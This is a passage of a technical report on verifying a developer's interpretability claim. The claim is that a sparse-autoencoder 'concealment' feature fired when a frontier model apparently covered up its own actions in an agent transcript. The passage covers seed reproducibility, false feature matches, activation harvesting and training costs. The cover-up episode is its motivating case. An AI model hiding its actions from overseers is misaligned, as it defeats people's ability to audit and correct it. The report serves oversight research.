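| 0.50 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 1 |

Using average values of p, the formula gives estimates of nine runs for Llama 3 8B and three for GPT-2. But p should be the value for the disputed feature, and the average over a dictionary can be a poor substitute. If every feature in the nine Pythia-160M dictionaries had a 42 percent chance of recurring in each other run, only 0.58^8, or 1.3 percent, would be absent from all eight. Paulo and Belrose found that about 35 percent were absent.

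An average recurrence rate understates how many features a few runs will miss, because some features nearly always recur and others hardly ever do. Suppose three quarters of features have a 0.98 chance of appearing in any given run and the rest have a 0.06 chance, for an average of 0.75. Three runs will miss almost none of the first group but 83 percent of the second, or 21 percent of all features. Using the average for every feature would predict 1.6 percent. Six more runs only bring the figure down to 14 percent, because nine runs still miss 57 percent of the second group.

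A developer that relies on a feature should therefore train several dictionaries with different seeds and report the fraction that contain it. If the feature reappears in five out of five, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that p is at least 0.55, and a reviewer repeating the recipe would need four runs. Ten out of ten raises the lower bound to 0.74 and reduces the reviewer's runs to three. The developer can do this more easily than anyone else because it already has the model and the recorded activations.

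If the developer has trained only one dictionary, its statistics can give a cheaper but rougher guide to which features would recur in another run. Lim and colleagues built a predictor from six such statistics. Given one feature that recurred and one that didn't, it ranked the recurring one higher 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent using only how often each feature was active. The most informative statistic was how close a feature's direction lay to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones, which the team had not expected. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on models up to six times as large, but nobody has tested it on a model close to frontier size.

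A miss counts for more when the developer has reported a higher recurrence rate, p. Suppose a feature that is a fluke of one run would never recur. If the developer reports p = 0.95, a single miss is 20 times as likely for a fluke as for a feature with that rate, and the reviewer has good grounds to challenge the claim. If p = 0.3, a single miss is only 1.4 times as likely for a fluke and is weak evidence against the claim. If p = 0.05, retraining is close to useless as a check, and the developer should not rest a safety argument on that feature alone.

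A rate measured with the developer's recipe applies only to reruns of that recipe, and different text or a different width will usually lower it. The runs may also fail together. If the reviewer's text contains no examples of the concept, nine seeds will produce nine misses, and the formula will greatly overstate how informative they are. Varying the text between runs reduces this risk. Comparing the reviewer's own dictionaries with each other guards against stopping training too early. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, when computing is limited, the reconstruction error can appear to have settled while directions from different seeds are barely more alike than random ones. If the reviewer's own runs do not match each other, the reviewer can conclude very little from their failure to match the developer's.

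Repeated failures to find a feature, even when well supported, suggest only that this kind of training does not reliably find it. The model may still represent the concept, perhaps through a combination of features or a direction that each run divides up differently.

### When a match is real

A match also needs checking, because a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 allows the two directions to be 46 degrees apart. At that angle, one direction accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. A very wide dictionary also has many candidates, so one might pass the threshold by chance.

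The risk that purely random directions match by chance depends on the number of dimensions. In a space of 40 dimensions, a random direction has about a 1 in 5.7 million chance of reaching a similarity of 0.7 with a given feature. A dictionary of 131,072 features would contain such a match about 2 percent of the time, and one of 16,777,216 would contain about three on average. A large model's activations have several thousand dimensions, which makes the chance negligible at any practical dictionary size. Lim and colleagues confirmed this on a small scale by rotating one dictionary at random, which destroys any real correspondence with the other, and found that no feature reached 0.7.

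But real activations do not fill the space evenly, so the more likely error is a match with a neighbouring concept. A large dictionary might have separate features for secrecy, discretion, encryption and deleting files, and several could be close to the developer's concealment feature. The reviewer should check whether the matched features are active on the same tokens. Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between the strengths of matched features across tokens, and a correlation near zero for the second-best candidates. But their dictionaries had only 8,192 features, and the second-best candidate in a dictionary of 16 million could behave much more like the best one.

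Other evidence suggests that features with similar directions can behave differently. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) compares dictionaries of different widths or sparsities from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's published collection for its Gemma 2 models. In two comparisons, pairs of features with a similarity above 0.7 activated most strongly at the same token only 43 and 39 percent of the time, even though most pairs were well above that threshold. Reviewers who found a matching direction for the cover-up claim would therefore still need to check the feature on the original transcript.

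A match between two dictionaries also means little if both started from the same weights. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every Gemma Scope dictionary started from the same seed, which could make them look more alike than independent runs would. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.93 between two runs with different seeds on PaliGemma 2, a model that handles images and text. But over 99.5 percent of features had their best match at the same position in both dictionaries. Independent random starts would have scrambled the order, so both runs presumably began from the same trained dictionary. A reviewer should use a new random start unless the rerun is meant only to catch mistakes.

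Similar labels are no substitute for comparing separate training runs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained dictionaries while keeping some parts at or near random values. These dictionaries scored 0.87 on an automatic test of how well labels predict a feature's activity, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise found that features from a randomly initialised GPT-2, which had learned nothing, could receive high label scores. Far fewer of those features recurred across seeds, so recurrence distinguished the trained model from the random one better than labels did.

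The reviewer can estimate the rate of false matches by searching for comparison directions alongside the disputed one, such as the developer's features for neighbouring concepts. This rate matters more as the number of runs grows, because a 5 percent chance of a false match in each run becomes a 37 percent chance of at least one in nine runs. A better rule, fixed in advance, is to require a match in at least two of three runs. A feature with p = 0.95 would then pass 99 percent of the time, and a false one less than 1 percent of the time.

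A feature that passes would very probably appear again if the dictionary were retrained on this model with a different random seed, though its label could still be wrong.

### Training for consistency

The reviewer can also combine several runs into one dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of their GPT-2 dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. They then trained the new dictionary briefly, on about 2 million tokens. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features. A modest number of source runs gave most of the benefit.

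This kind of pooling suits a reviewer who wants a reliable dictionary for checking whether a known feature exists. It is poorly suited to claims that no concerning features were active, because selecting the most repeatable features may discard the rare ones the reviewer is looking for. For those claims, the reviewer should keep every distinct feature from every run and treat the unstable ones as leads.

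Another approach is to make each run more consistent. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a method called ConSDL, which searches for the best strengths separately for each activation, whereas an ordinary encoder computes them all in one pass. The search takes 30 rounds of adjustment, followed by a few more to correct strengths that the sparsity penalty has made too low. ConSDL then updates the directions, with an extra penalty on features that are active together and point in nearly the same direction.

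Across four small vision and language models, the average similarity between matched features was 0.84. This was 17.6 percent above the average of six existing methods, but only 1.9 percent above the best of them. The consistency of the strengths improved more, by 13.3 percent over the best alternative. At the largest width tested on Pythia-160M, training took about 10 times as long per token as TopK and used about 12 times as many operations.

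For the same money, a reviewer could train about ten TopK dictionaries. That is more than enough for a feature with p = 0.3, so ConSDL makes sense mainly for features that ordinary training almost never repeats. It is also limited as a check on someone else's work, because high agreement between ConSDL runs does not guarantee agreement with a developer's TopK dictionary. In one case, five ConSDL features each had a similarity above 0.7 to a single "beer bottle" feature from an ordinary dictionary, because ConSDL had divided the concept into parts such as bottle necks and bubbles. Choi and colleagues do not claim that the gains extend to models with billions of parameters or to much wider dictionaries.

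Jedryszek and Crook tried a cheaper change, a small penalty on the size of the weights. On Pythia-70M, it raised the share of live features that recurred under a strict test from under 2 percent to about 35 percent, but it also left about 90 percent of the dictionary's features dead. They suspect that much of the benefit came from having fewer features. If so, the penalty would be a poor choice for a reviewer who is paying for a wide dictionary.

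### Planning for a frontier model

No published seed study covers a frontier model. The largest language model in the studies described here is Llama 3 8B, and the widest dictionaries have about 131,000 features, the width of the small run. Rates for the medium and large runs are therefore guesses, and the effect of width is too inconsistent to extrapolate. At one layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable share fell from 68 to 51 percent when they quadrupled the dictionary's width. Quadrupling the width raised the unstable share from 6 to 47 percent at one layer of Pythia-160M but lowered it from 22 to 9 percent at an early layer of GPT-2.

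Three runs are a reasonable minimum when the developer has documented a high reappearance rate for the feature. Without that figure, a reviewer should plan for about nine, since the 30 percent result comes from the largest model tested. Each extra run repeats the training but can reuse activations already recorded. Measured by features times tokens, nine medium runs would take only about 4 percent as much training compute as a single large one. For a broad feature like concealment, the repeated medium runs are a better use of money.

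## Collecting activations from a frontier model

A reviewer who trains several dictionaries has to collect the activations only once. The most detailed public account of collecting them from a very large model is Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from February 2026. Goodfire recorded activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking over 3 billion tokens, roughly half the length of English Wikipedia.

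### From text to disk

The text first goes into an inference server, the software that companies use to run a model for many users at once. Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source inference server. Without this kind of software the job is impractical, because processing 3 billion tokens at 100 tokens per second would take 347 days.

The inference server SGLang gets its speed partly by joining tokens from unrelated documents into one batch, cutting long documents into chunks, and splitting the model across eight GPUs. Because of the split, each GPU has only part of the result for much of a layer's computation. Goodfire copies the residual stream at the end of the layer, just after the GPUs merge their parts, so it doesn't have to assemble the complete activation itself.

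The activations then have to leave the GPUs without stalling the model. Goodfire's code first copies them to a spare area of GPU memory, which is quick. A separate process moves them to the computer's main memory, and another compresses them and writes them to disk. The model can keep running if disk writes briefly fall behind.

Before saving anything, the software has to undo the server's rearranging by separating the documents in each batch and labelling every activation with its document and position. The dictionary could be trained without these labels, but people need them to work out what a feature means. If the positions were off by one, training would look normal, but every feature would seem to respond to a neighbouring token. That could ruin a check of the cover-up claim, which depends on knowing what features were active as the model wrote one particular line.

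### Why reading is faster than writing

GPUs can process thousands of tokens of existing text in parallel, but a model generating text must choose each token before it can start on the next. Each step produces only one token per conversation, and the GPUs must still fetch the model's weights and its record of each conversation from memory. Memory speed therefore limits generation, and much of the GPUs' arithmetic capacity goes unused.

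Running many conversations together narrows the gap between reading and generation speed. Baseten's *Kimi K2 Thinking at 140+ TPS on NVIDIA Blackwell* describes an eight-GPU setup, tuned for quick responses, that generates a little over 140 tokens per second. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports generating 24,000 tokens per second per eight-GPU server, using large batches on a cluster of 128 GPUs. Reading was still more than twice as fast, at 56,000 tokens per second per server.

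A reviewer can use the faster mode even for the model's own conversations. The reviewer saves the text the model generates, then runs it back through the model while software records the activations. These match the activations during generation, apart from small rounding differences, provided that the reviewer uses the same version of the model and the complete text, including instructions and hidden reasoning.

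### GPU-hours and disk space

Goodfire's system handled 14,000 tokens per second on one node while recording. For the medium run, that gives

3,000,000,000 ÷ 14,000 ≈ 214,000 seconds ≈ 60 hours on one node

60 hours × 8 GPUs ≈ 480 GPU-hours

Ten nodes can finish in six hours.

The disk space needed depends on how many numbers each activation contains. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 7,168 for Kimi K2, the model that Kimi K2 Thinking was developed from. At two bytes per number, 3 billion activations would take up 43 TB. Goodfire reports about 33 TB after compression, or 11,000 bytes per token, which is consistent with activations of that size.

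| Run | Tokens | GPU-hours | Time on ten nodes | Disk space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 billion | 80 | 1 hour | 5.5 TB |
| Medium | 3 billion | 480 | 6 hours | 33 TB |
| Large | 40 billion | 6,300 | 3.3 days | 440 TB |

Goodfire does not name its GPUs, so the hours are harder to convert into a cost. SGLang's *Kimi K2.6* guide, which covers a later model in the same family, specifies at least 140 GB of memory per GPU and lists eight NVIDIA H200s as a suitable setup. H200s are a plausible guess for Goodfire's nodes too.

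A well-tuned cluster could probably use fewer GPU-hours than the table shows. At the input-processing speed that LMSYS measured on H200s, the medium run would take about 120 GPU-hours. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports that newer GPUs each processed 26,156 input tokens per second with DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which are similar in design to Kimi K2. At that speed, the medium run would take about 32 GPU-hours. But neither benchmark included recording activations, and both used inputs of only 2,000 tokens.

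Poor engineering can raise the cost far more than old hardware. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach on its ten nodes would have taken closer to a week, or about 13,000 GPU-hours. The table is best read as the cost for a team that has adapted an inference server competently but has not fully optimized it.

### Storing or recomputing

Saving the activations makes sense when the reviewer plans several training runs. Nine medium runs need 480 GPU-hours of model time if they share one saved set of activations, and about 4,300 if the reviewer collects activations again for each run. The reviewer can also shuffle saved activations differently for each run. This is useful because most of the seed studies kept the text in the same order in every run, which may have made their dictionaries look more alike.

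Storage becomes a serious problem at the size of the large run. Moving 440 TB over a 10-gigabit-per-second network connection takes about four days, and every training run has to read all of it again. Reviewers can instead stream the activations straight into training and then delete them. One stream can train several dictionaries with different seeds, so reviewers don't necessarily have to collect the activations again for each one. Streaming requires the model and the training code to run at the same time and at matching speeds. It also needs a large temporary store for shuffling, because neighbouring tokens from one document have similar activations.

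The text is worth keeping whichever method the reviewer chooses. At four bytes per token, the text for the medium run takes up 12 GB, compared with 33 TB for the activations. Anyone with the text and the same version of the model can recreate the activations later. A reviewer with only temporary access to the model has a stronger reason to save the activations too, if the developer allows it.

### One layer or several

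Recording more layers adds little computation, because the model already computes every layer up to the last one recorded. Storage, however, grows in proportion to the number of layers, and all 61 layers of Kimi K2 would take up about 2,000 TB for the medium run. A reviewer who needs only one layer can stop the model after it. If that layer is two thirds of the way through, this would cut the computation from 480 GPU-hours to about 320.

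Developers do not agree on the best layer. Anthropic chose one about two thirds of the way through its model, and OpenAI chose one five sixths of the way through. Goodfire used layer 19 of 32 in a small Llama model and layer 50 of 80 in a larger one, both around three fifths. The choice affects the comparison because each layer changes the residual stream, so a direction that represents concealment at one layer may represent it less well at another.

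"About two thirds" is also too vague for a rerun. In a model with 61 layers, it could mean any of several layers around the 41st. If the developer won't be more specific, the reviewer could record five candidate layers in one pass, which would take 165 TB of storage for the medium run. The developer's direction, if available, could then help identify the right layer before the reviewer pays for any training.

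Some uses need more than one layer. Latent Space's interview with two Goodfire employees, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, includes a demonstration of steering a feature for Gen-Z slang across multiple layers of Kimi K2. The cover-up claim concerns activity at a single point in the model, so one correctly chosen layer is enough.

### Choosing the text

Web pages are a poor choice for testing the cover-up claim, even though they are cheap and plentiful, because they contain few long agent tasks like the one in which the episode took place. The Kimi Team describes multi-step reasoning, long-term planning and tool use as "rare in natural data", and had to create much of its own training data for them.

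Suppose, for example, that an AI agent hiding its own actions comes up once in 100,000 tokens of agent transcripts but only once in a billion tokens of web text. By the frequency rule, the medium run can hold concepts that occur about once in a million tokens, so it could hold this one if trained on the transcripts but not if trained on the web text.

| Share of agent transcripts | Examples in 3 billion tokens | Overall frequency | Own feature in the medium run? |
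|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | once in 1 billion tokens | Very unlikely |
| 1% | about 300 | once in 10 million | Unlikely |
| 10% | about 3,000 | once in 1 million | Borderline |
| 50% | about 15,000 | once in 200,000 | Likely |

A reviewer using only web text would find no match for the developer's concealment feature and might conclude that it was a fluke. The same gap in the data would mislead a reviewer in the developer's favour if they were checking a claim that no concerning features were active.

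A broad feature for concealment, learned from novels and news reports, might still be active on the disputed transcript. If none is, reviewers can compare the dictionary's reconstruction error on the transcript with its error on ordinary training text. If the transcript's error is much higher, the dictionary covers that kind of text badly, and failing to find a concealment feature is weak evidence that the model didn't represent concealment. A low error is less informative, because the dictionary could still lack the disputed feature.

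Goodfire trained two dictionaries on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, using text chosen to suit the model. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes one dictionary trained on a custom collection of reasoning text and another trained on a large public set of mathematical reasoning. The general reasoning dictionary contained features for behaviours such as backtracking, in which the model abandons one approach and tries another. The mathematical one had only 28,672 features, less than a quarter of the small run's width, according to the settings file in Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*. The results suggest that even a narrow dictionary can learn useful features from suitable text. But Goodfire did not report a comparison with web text, so some of these features might have appeared with web text too.

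Dictionaries for a small model trained to imitate R1 could help settle this. Neuronpedia, a public library of dictionaries, hosts one trained on 800 million tokens of mathematical reasoning and another trained on an equal mixture of web text and reasoning. Comparing such dictionaries at the same layer, with several random seeds for each training text, would show how much the text changes the features.

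The R1 work also gives a reason to include whole transcripts. Goodfire found that the pattern of active features shifted strongly between the prompt, the model's reasoning and its final answer. The first shift came only after R1's stock opening, "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…", which R1 seemed to process as part of the prompt. Text without the reasoning would therefore omit many of the activations in which a plan to conceal something might appear. Some developers show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, so an outside reviewer may need the developer to supply the full version.

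Near the end of that opening, Goodfire also found tokens with far stronger activations than normal. Because training minimises squared error, a few such tokens can strongly influence the dictionary. A reviewer should exclude them or follow whatever rule the developer used.

Transcripts from a different model are a risky substitute. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch post for a newer model, warns that its output quality can become highly unstable if it takes over a session from another model. Its activations on such a session may also be unusual. It would be safer to have the model under review write its own transcripts.

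Generating agent transcripts with the model need not take much computing. Suppose they make up 10 percent of the medium run, or 300 million tokens, and the model wrote half of those, while the rest were files and command output. Writing 150 million tokens would take about 14 GPU-hours at the speed LMSYS measured for Kimi K2. The real figure would be higher because LMSYS puts typical agent inputs at 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, far longer than the inputs in its benchmark. The commands also take time to run.

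Long transcripts also provide less variety. At 40,000 tokens per session, 300 million tokens come from only 7,500 sessions, and a single session may repeat the same few files and ideas. The reviewer should spread the sessions across many tasks, including innocent ones such as tidying temporary files, so that the dictionary has a chance to learn the difference between tidying and concealment.

### Larger and closed models

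Kimi K2 uses about 32.6 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, and the computation needed per token depends mainly on these active parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, so each token takes about 3.2 times as much arithmetic as in Kimi K2. If speed falls in proportion, the small, medium and large runs need about 250, 1,500 and 20,000 GPU-hours. Storage stays the same because each activation in Kimi K3 also has 7,168 numbers.

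Benchmarks suggest that the slowdown could be larger. SGLang's *Kimi K3* guide reports between 1,652 and 4,550 tokens read per second per GPU on sixteen GB200s, depending on how engineers split the model across the GPUs. The fastest result is 5.7 times slower than LMSYS's result for DeepSeek on the same type of GPU, although Kimi K3 has only 2.8 times as many active parameters. The number of parameters explains only part of the gap, because the tests also used different settings and lengths of text. At SGLang's speeds, the medium run would take between 180 and 500 GPU-hours, not counting the time added by recording.

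Generating text while collecting activations would be a much more expensive mistake with a model this large. The cloud company Lambda tested Kimi K3 on sixteen B200 GPUs, with requests that each had 8,192 tokens to read and 2,048 to write. Throughput was about 1,492 tokens per second in total. At that rate, 3 billion tokens would take around 8,900 GPU-hours.

The minimum hardware also grows. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 TB, as do those of its successor, K3.1 Pro, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). SGLang's guide lists a minimum of sixteen H200s, twice as many as for Kimi K2.6, or eight of the newer B300s.

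Kimi K3 also makes it less clear what a reviewer should record. In most models, later layers receive only the running total in the residual stream. Kimi K3 instead lets them retrieve selected results from earlier layers. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a bank of earlier attention outputs that the model carries through its layers, which required special code. A dictionary trained on the running total alone could miss information that reaches later layers through the bank. Recording the bank as well would multiply the storage needed. In either case, the reviewer and the developer would need to record the same thing for their features to be comparable.

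For closed models such as Claude and GPT, an outsider cannot do these sums with any confidence. Their developers do not usually publish the number of active parameters, the length of an activation or the reading speed on their own hardware. The estimates here could be several times too low for the largest of them. A developer could remove most of the uncertainty by disclosing the last two figures:

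GPU-hours = tokens ÷ (tokens per second per GPU × 3,600)

storage in bytes = tokens × numbers per activation × bytes per number

For example, if a closed model had activations twice as long as Kimi K2's and ran at a fifth of the speed, the medium run would take about 2,400 GPU-hours and, with similar compression, about 66 TB of storage.

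## Computing power and memory needed to train the dictionary

Once the activations are on disk, the frontier model has no further part in the work. The reviewer trains the dictionary separately, and the computing depends mainly on three numbers: the length of an activation (d), the width of the dictionary (n) and the number of tokens (T). For dense training, in which the code does arithmetic for every feature on every token,

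operations ≈ 12 × d × n × T

### Counting the operations

The encoder has d weights for each of n features. Applying a weight takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so computing the encoder sums for one token takes 2 × d × n operations. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) lists six computations in each training step, each about this size in dense code. Two produce the reconstruction. The other four produce gradients, which measure how the loss would change if a number changed slightly, and so show which way to adjust that number.

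| Computation | Purpose | Dense operations per token | With sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward pass | Compute every feature's encoder sum | 2dn | 2dn |
| Decoder forward pass | Add up the directions of the active features | 2dn | 2dk |
| Strength gradient | Find how each strength affects the loss | 2dn | 2dk |
| Decoder gradient | Find how to adjust the directions | 2dn | 2dk |
| Encoder gradient | Find how to adjust the encoder weights | 2dn | 2dk |
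| Constant gradient | Find how to adjust the constant list c | 2dn | close to 0 |

The last row applies when the encoder subtracts c from the activation before computing its sums, as OpenAI's does. Without that step, the total is nearer 10 × d × n.

Most of this arithmetic is multiplication by zero, because only k features are active on each token. Gao and colleagues wrote sparse kernels, small GPU programs that skip the inactive features. With 64 active features out of 1,048,576, the figures in the middle four rows shrink by a factor of about 16,000. The encoder's forward pass stays dense because every sum must be computed to find which features are active. The total therefore falls towards 2 × d × n × T, a sixth of the dense figure.

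### From operations to GPU-hours

Published timings can convert these counts into hours. In August 2026, a Goodfire researcher posting as chanind-goodfire, in *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, reported training 1,048,576 features on a single H100, a widely used NVIDIA data-centre GPU. The activations came from Gemma 2 2B and had 2,304 numbers each. One step, on 4,096 activations, took 0.78 seconds, which by the dense formula is

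12 × 2,304 × 1,048,576 × 4,096 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 1.5 × 10^14 operations per second

This rate is roughly 15 percent of the H100's 16-bit peak of about 989 trillion operations per second. The estimates below for the three runs assume that efficiency and activations of 7,168 numbers, as in Kimi K2.

| Run | Dense operations | H100-hours, dense | H100-hours, sparse kernels at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5.6 × 10^18 | 11 | 2 |
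| Medium | 2.7 × 10^20 | 500 | 85 |
| Large | 5.8 × 10^22 | 108,000 | 18,000 |

The GPU time needed to harvest activations from the frontier model grows only with the number of tokens, while the time needed to train the dictionary grows with tokens times width. At Goodfire's harvesting speed, the two tasks take about the same GPU time for a dictionary of a million features, and training takes most of it for wider dictionaries.

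The 15 percent was measured over only 200 training steps, using code that ran somewhat slower to save memory. The same GPU reached nearly 24 percent of its peak with a faster version at half the width. At that rate, the medium run would drop to about 320 GPU-hours.

Other groups' timings suggest that the estimates are reasonable for good code and too low for ordinary code. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, trained 524,288 features on the same model with eight H200s, which do arithmetic at the same speed as H100s. They took 70 seconds per million tokens, while the single H100 in the Goodfire experiments took about 62 seconds at the same width. Vafaii and colleagues used 32-bit numbers and divided a small batch among eight GPUs, which probably explains most of the difference. At their efficiency, the medium run would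 take about 2,900 GPU-hours. Their timings do support the way the formula scales with the number of features, since four times as many features took 3.9 times as long.

Training times for transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict the output of part of a layer from its input, provide another check. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports about three hours on one H200 for most of its single-layer transcoders, each trained on roughly 0.49 billion tokens. Adjusting for a frontier model's longer activations raises this to about eight hours, close to the 11 estimated for the small run, although the transcoders' widths ranged from 32,000 to a million. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports about three H100-hours to train small dictionaries on 300 million tokens, including the time to run the language model.

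The other check is closer to the medium run in size. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on Llama 3.2 1B using *CLT-Forge*, a software library from a mostly academic team. Each of the transcoder's features can contribute to several layers, so it has roughly 20 billion weights, compared with 15 billion for the medium dictionary. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s. Scaled to the medium run's weights and tokens, that is about 1,000 GPU-hours, twice the estimate.

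### When one GPU is not enough

The encoder and decoder together have 2 × d × n weights. Training also needs a gradient for each weight, and the usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages per weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. These averages are the optimizer state. In full precision, each of the four numbers takes four bytes:

memory in bytes = 2 × d × n × 16

Lower precision reduces the 16 bytes per parameter to 8 if every number takes two bytes, or to 6 if the numbers in the optimizer state take one byte each and the rest take two. The table gives the results in GiB (about 1.07 billion bytes each).

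| Run | Weights | All 32-bit | All 16-bit | 16-bit with 8-bit optimizer state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.9 billion | 28 | 14 | 10.5 |
| Medium | 15 billion | 224 | 112 | 84 |
| Large | 241 billion | 3,584 | 1,792 | 1,344 |

An H100 has about 79 GiB of usable memory. The small run fits on one H100 at any of these precisions and finishes in half a day. The medium run doesn't fit on one at any of them, and the large run needs at least 46 GPUs at full precision or 17 at the lowest precision.

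Goodfire's dictionary of a million features fit on one H100 only because activations in Gemma 2 2B have less than a third as many dimensions as those in Kimi K2. The formula gives 27 GiB for that dictionary, but the measured peak was 45.5 GiB. The other 18.5 GiB held intermediate results, such as the encoder sums for every token in the batch. A reviewer should allow for a similar amount of memory beyond the formula's estimate.

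One node of eight H100s is ample for the medium run. It has over 600 GiB of GPU memory, enough to train in full precision, and would finish in under three days. A reviewer studying a model the size of Kimi K2 needs a node like this anyway to harvest the activations.

### Splitting a dictionary across GPUs

The simplest way to use several GPUs is to put a complete copy of the dictionary on each and give each copy different tokens. This speeds up the small run but doesn't help when one copy is too big for a single GPU. The alternative is to divide the features among the GPUs. Each GPU processes the same tokens but computes only its share of the features, and the GPUs add up their partial reconstructions. Draye and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the memory needed on each GPU and increased speed.

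Gao and colleagues at OpenAI split their 16,777,216-feature dictionary into 512 parts of 32,768 features each (512-way sharding). With TopK, the GPUs have to exchange data to find the strongest features across the whole dictionary. Gao and colleagues reduced this traffic by limiting the number of candidates from each part. JumpReLU and the L1 penalty don't require this comparison, because each feature's activity depends only on its own sum.

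Communication takes up a smaller share of training time when the GPUs do more work between exchanges. OpenAI therefore used 131,072 tokens per batch in most experiments, compared with the 2,048 or 4,096 typical of earlier work. With 16,777,216 features and two bytes per number, the encoder sums for a batch of this size take up 4,096 GiB, more than the dictionary's weights, gradients and optimizer state in full precision. Dividing the sums among 512 GPUs puts 8 GiB on each.

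Large batches are a disadvantage when training stops before convergence, as it does in all three example runs. Gao and colleagues found that batch size hardly affected the error at convergence but substantially affected the error at a fixed computing budget. With OpenAI's batch size, the small run would make only about 3,800 updates, compared with 122,000 with batches of 4,096.

Gao and colleagues say that a naive implementation can be ten times slower than theirs at the largest scales. If the large run takes 18,000 GPU-hours at best, a naive implementation could take 180,000. On 512 GPUs, the run would then last more than two weeks instead of a day and a half.

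Sparse kernels don't always save as much time as they should in theory, because fetching scattered weights from memory can take longer than the arithmetic. One of Shabalin and Piotrowski's designs could in principle run one part of the calculation up to 160 times faster than a dense encoder, but memory speed limited the practical speedup to about two times. Draye and colleagues found that when the dictionary had 16 times as many features as the activation had numbers, sparse decoding was faster than dense decoding only with fewer than about 50 active features. The limit rose to about 100 when the dictionary had 32 times as many. Their software switches to sparse decoding during training once few enough features are active.

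The small dictionary has only 18 features per activation dimension, so with 64 active features it might gain nothing from sparse decoding. The medium dictionary has 146 features per dimension, and the large one has over 2,300. Specialised kernels would save at most about 415 GPU-hours on the medium run, which may not justify the engineering work, but up to 90,000 on the large run.

The large run also has to shuffle activations from different documents across hundreds of machines. Anthropic describes this shuffling as one of its own engineering problems, and expects engineering to be a major bottleneck in interpretability research. Even with enough GPUs, a reviewer without an experienced systems team probably couldn't complete the large run at its lower estimate.

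### The hidden cost of low precision

Using fewer bits per number saves both memory and time. At 262,144 features, chanind-goodfire measured 49.6 GiB and 0.179 seconds per step in full precision. With 16-bit weights and 8-bit optimizer state, these fell to 22.5 GiB and 0.127 seconds. Recomputing intermediate results in blocks instead of storing them roughly halved the memory but made each step 31 to 39 percent slower. With recomputation, one GPU could train a dictionary of 524,288 features in full precision, and twice as many in low precision.

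To measure how this affects quality, the Goodfire study compared eleven combinations of precision on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B. Each dictionary had 32,768 features and was trained on 500 million tokens. On a standard benchmark of 113 tasks, which tests how well a few features can detect a concept, 8-bit optimizer state made no detectable difference. It lowered the score by 0.0027 on Gemma, less than the 0.0056 spread between full-precision runs with different seeds. There was also no clear loss in a test that used the features to alter the model's behaviour. Only 4-bit optimizer state measurably reduced quality.

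A second test, on the tokens at the start of each sequence, gave a very different result. The study had excluded these tokens from training. Their activations are unusually large, about 14 times the ordinary size in Gemma and 55 times in Qwen. In Gemma, the reconstruction error on these tokens compared with full precision as follows.

| Weights | Optimizer state | Error relative to full precision |
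|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 32-bit | 0.99 |
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 1.22 |
| 16-bit | 8-bit integers, stochastic rounding | 2.10 |
| 16-bit | 8-bit integers | 23.5 |
| 16-bit | 4-bit integers | 24.4 |
| 16-bit | 8-bit floating point | 65.7 |

The first two rows come from single runs and the others from three seeds each. 8-bit matrix multiplication was also harmless when the optimizer state stayed at 32 bits.

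Stochastic rounding removes most of the damage. Suppose a running average is 10, the computer can store only whole numbers, and each step should add 0.1. Rounding to the nearest value gives 10 every time, so the average never changes. Stochastic rounding gives 11 one time in ten and 10 otherwise, which is correct on average. In the million-feature run, it made each step about 1.6 percent slower and used no extra memory, so there is little reason to leave it out when training with 8-bit optimizer state.

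This failure matters to a safety reviewer because the disputed cover-up claim concerns only a handful of tokens in one transcript. If the dictionary reconstructs those tokens badly, its list of active features may be wrong for them even though the average scores look fine. A rounding choice could then lead the reviewer to contradict the developer's finding, or to confirm that no concerning features were active.

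However, the damage depended on large activations, not just on the inputs being rare. On another group of held-out tokens, whose activations were smaller than usual, all eleven combinations stayed within 24 percent of full precision. A reviewer can therefore check for this risk by comparing the size of the activations at the disputed tokens with their size on ordinary text. None of the tests looked for features that represent rare concepts, so it remains unclear whether low precision makes those features harder to learn.

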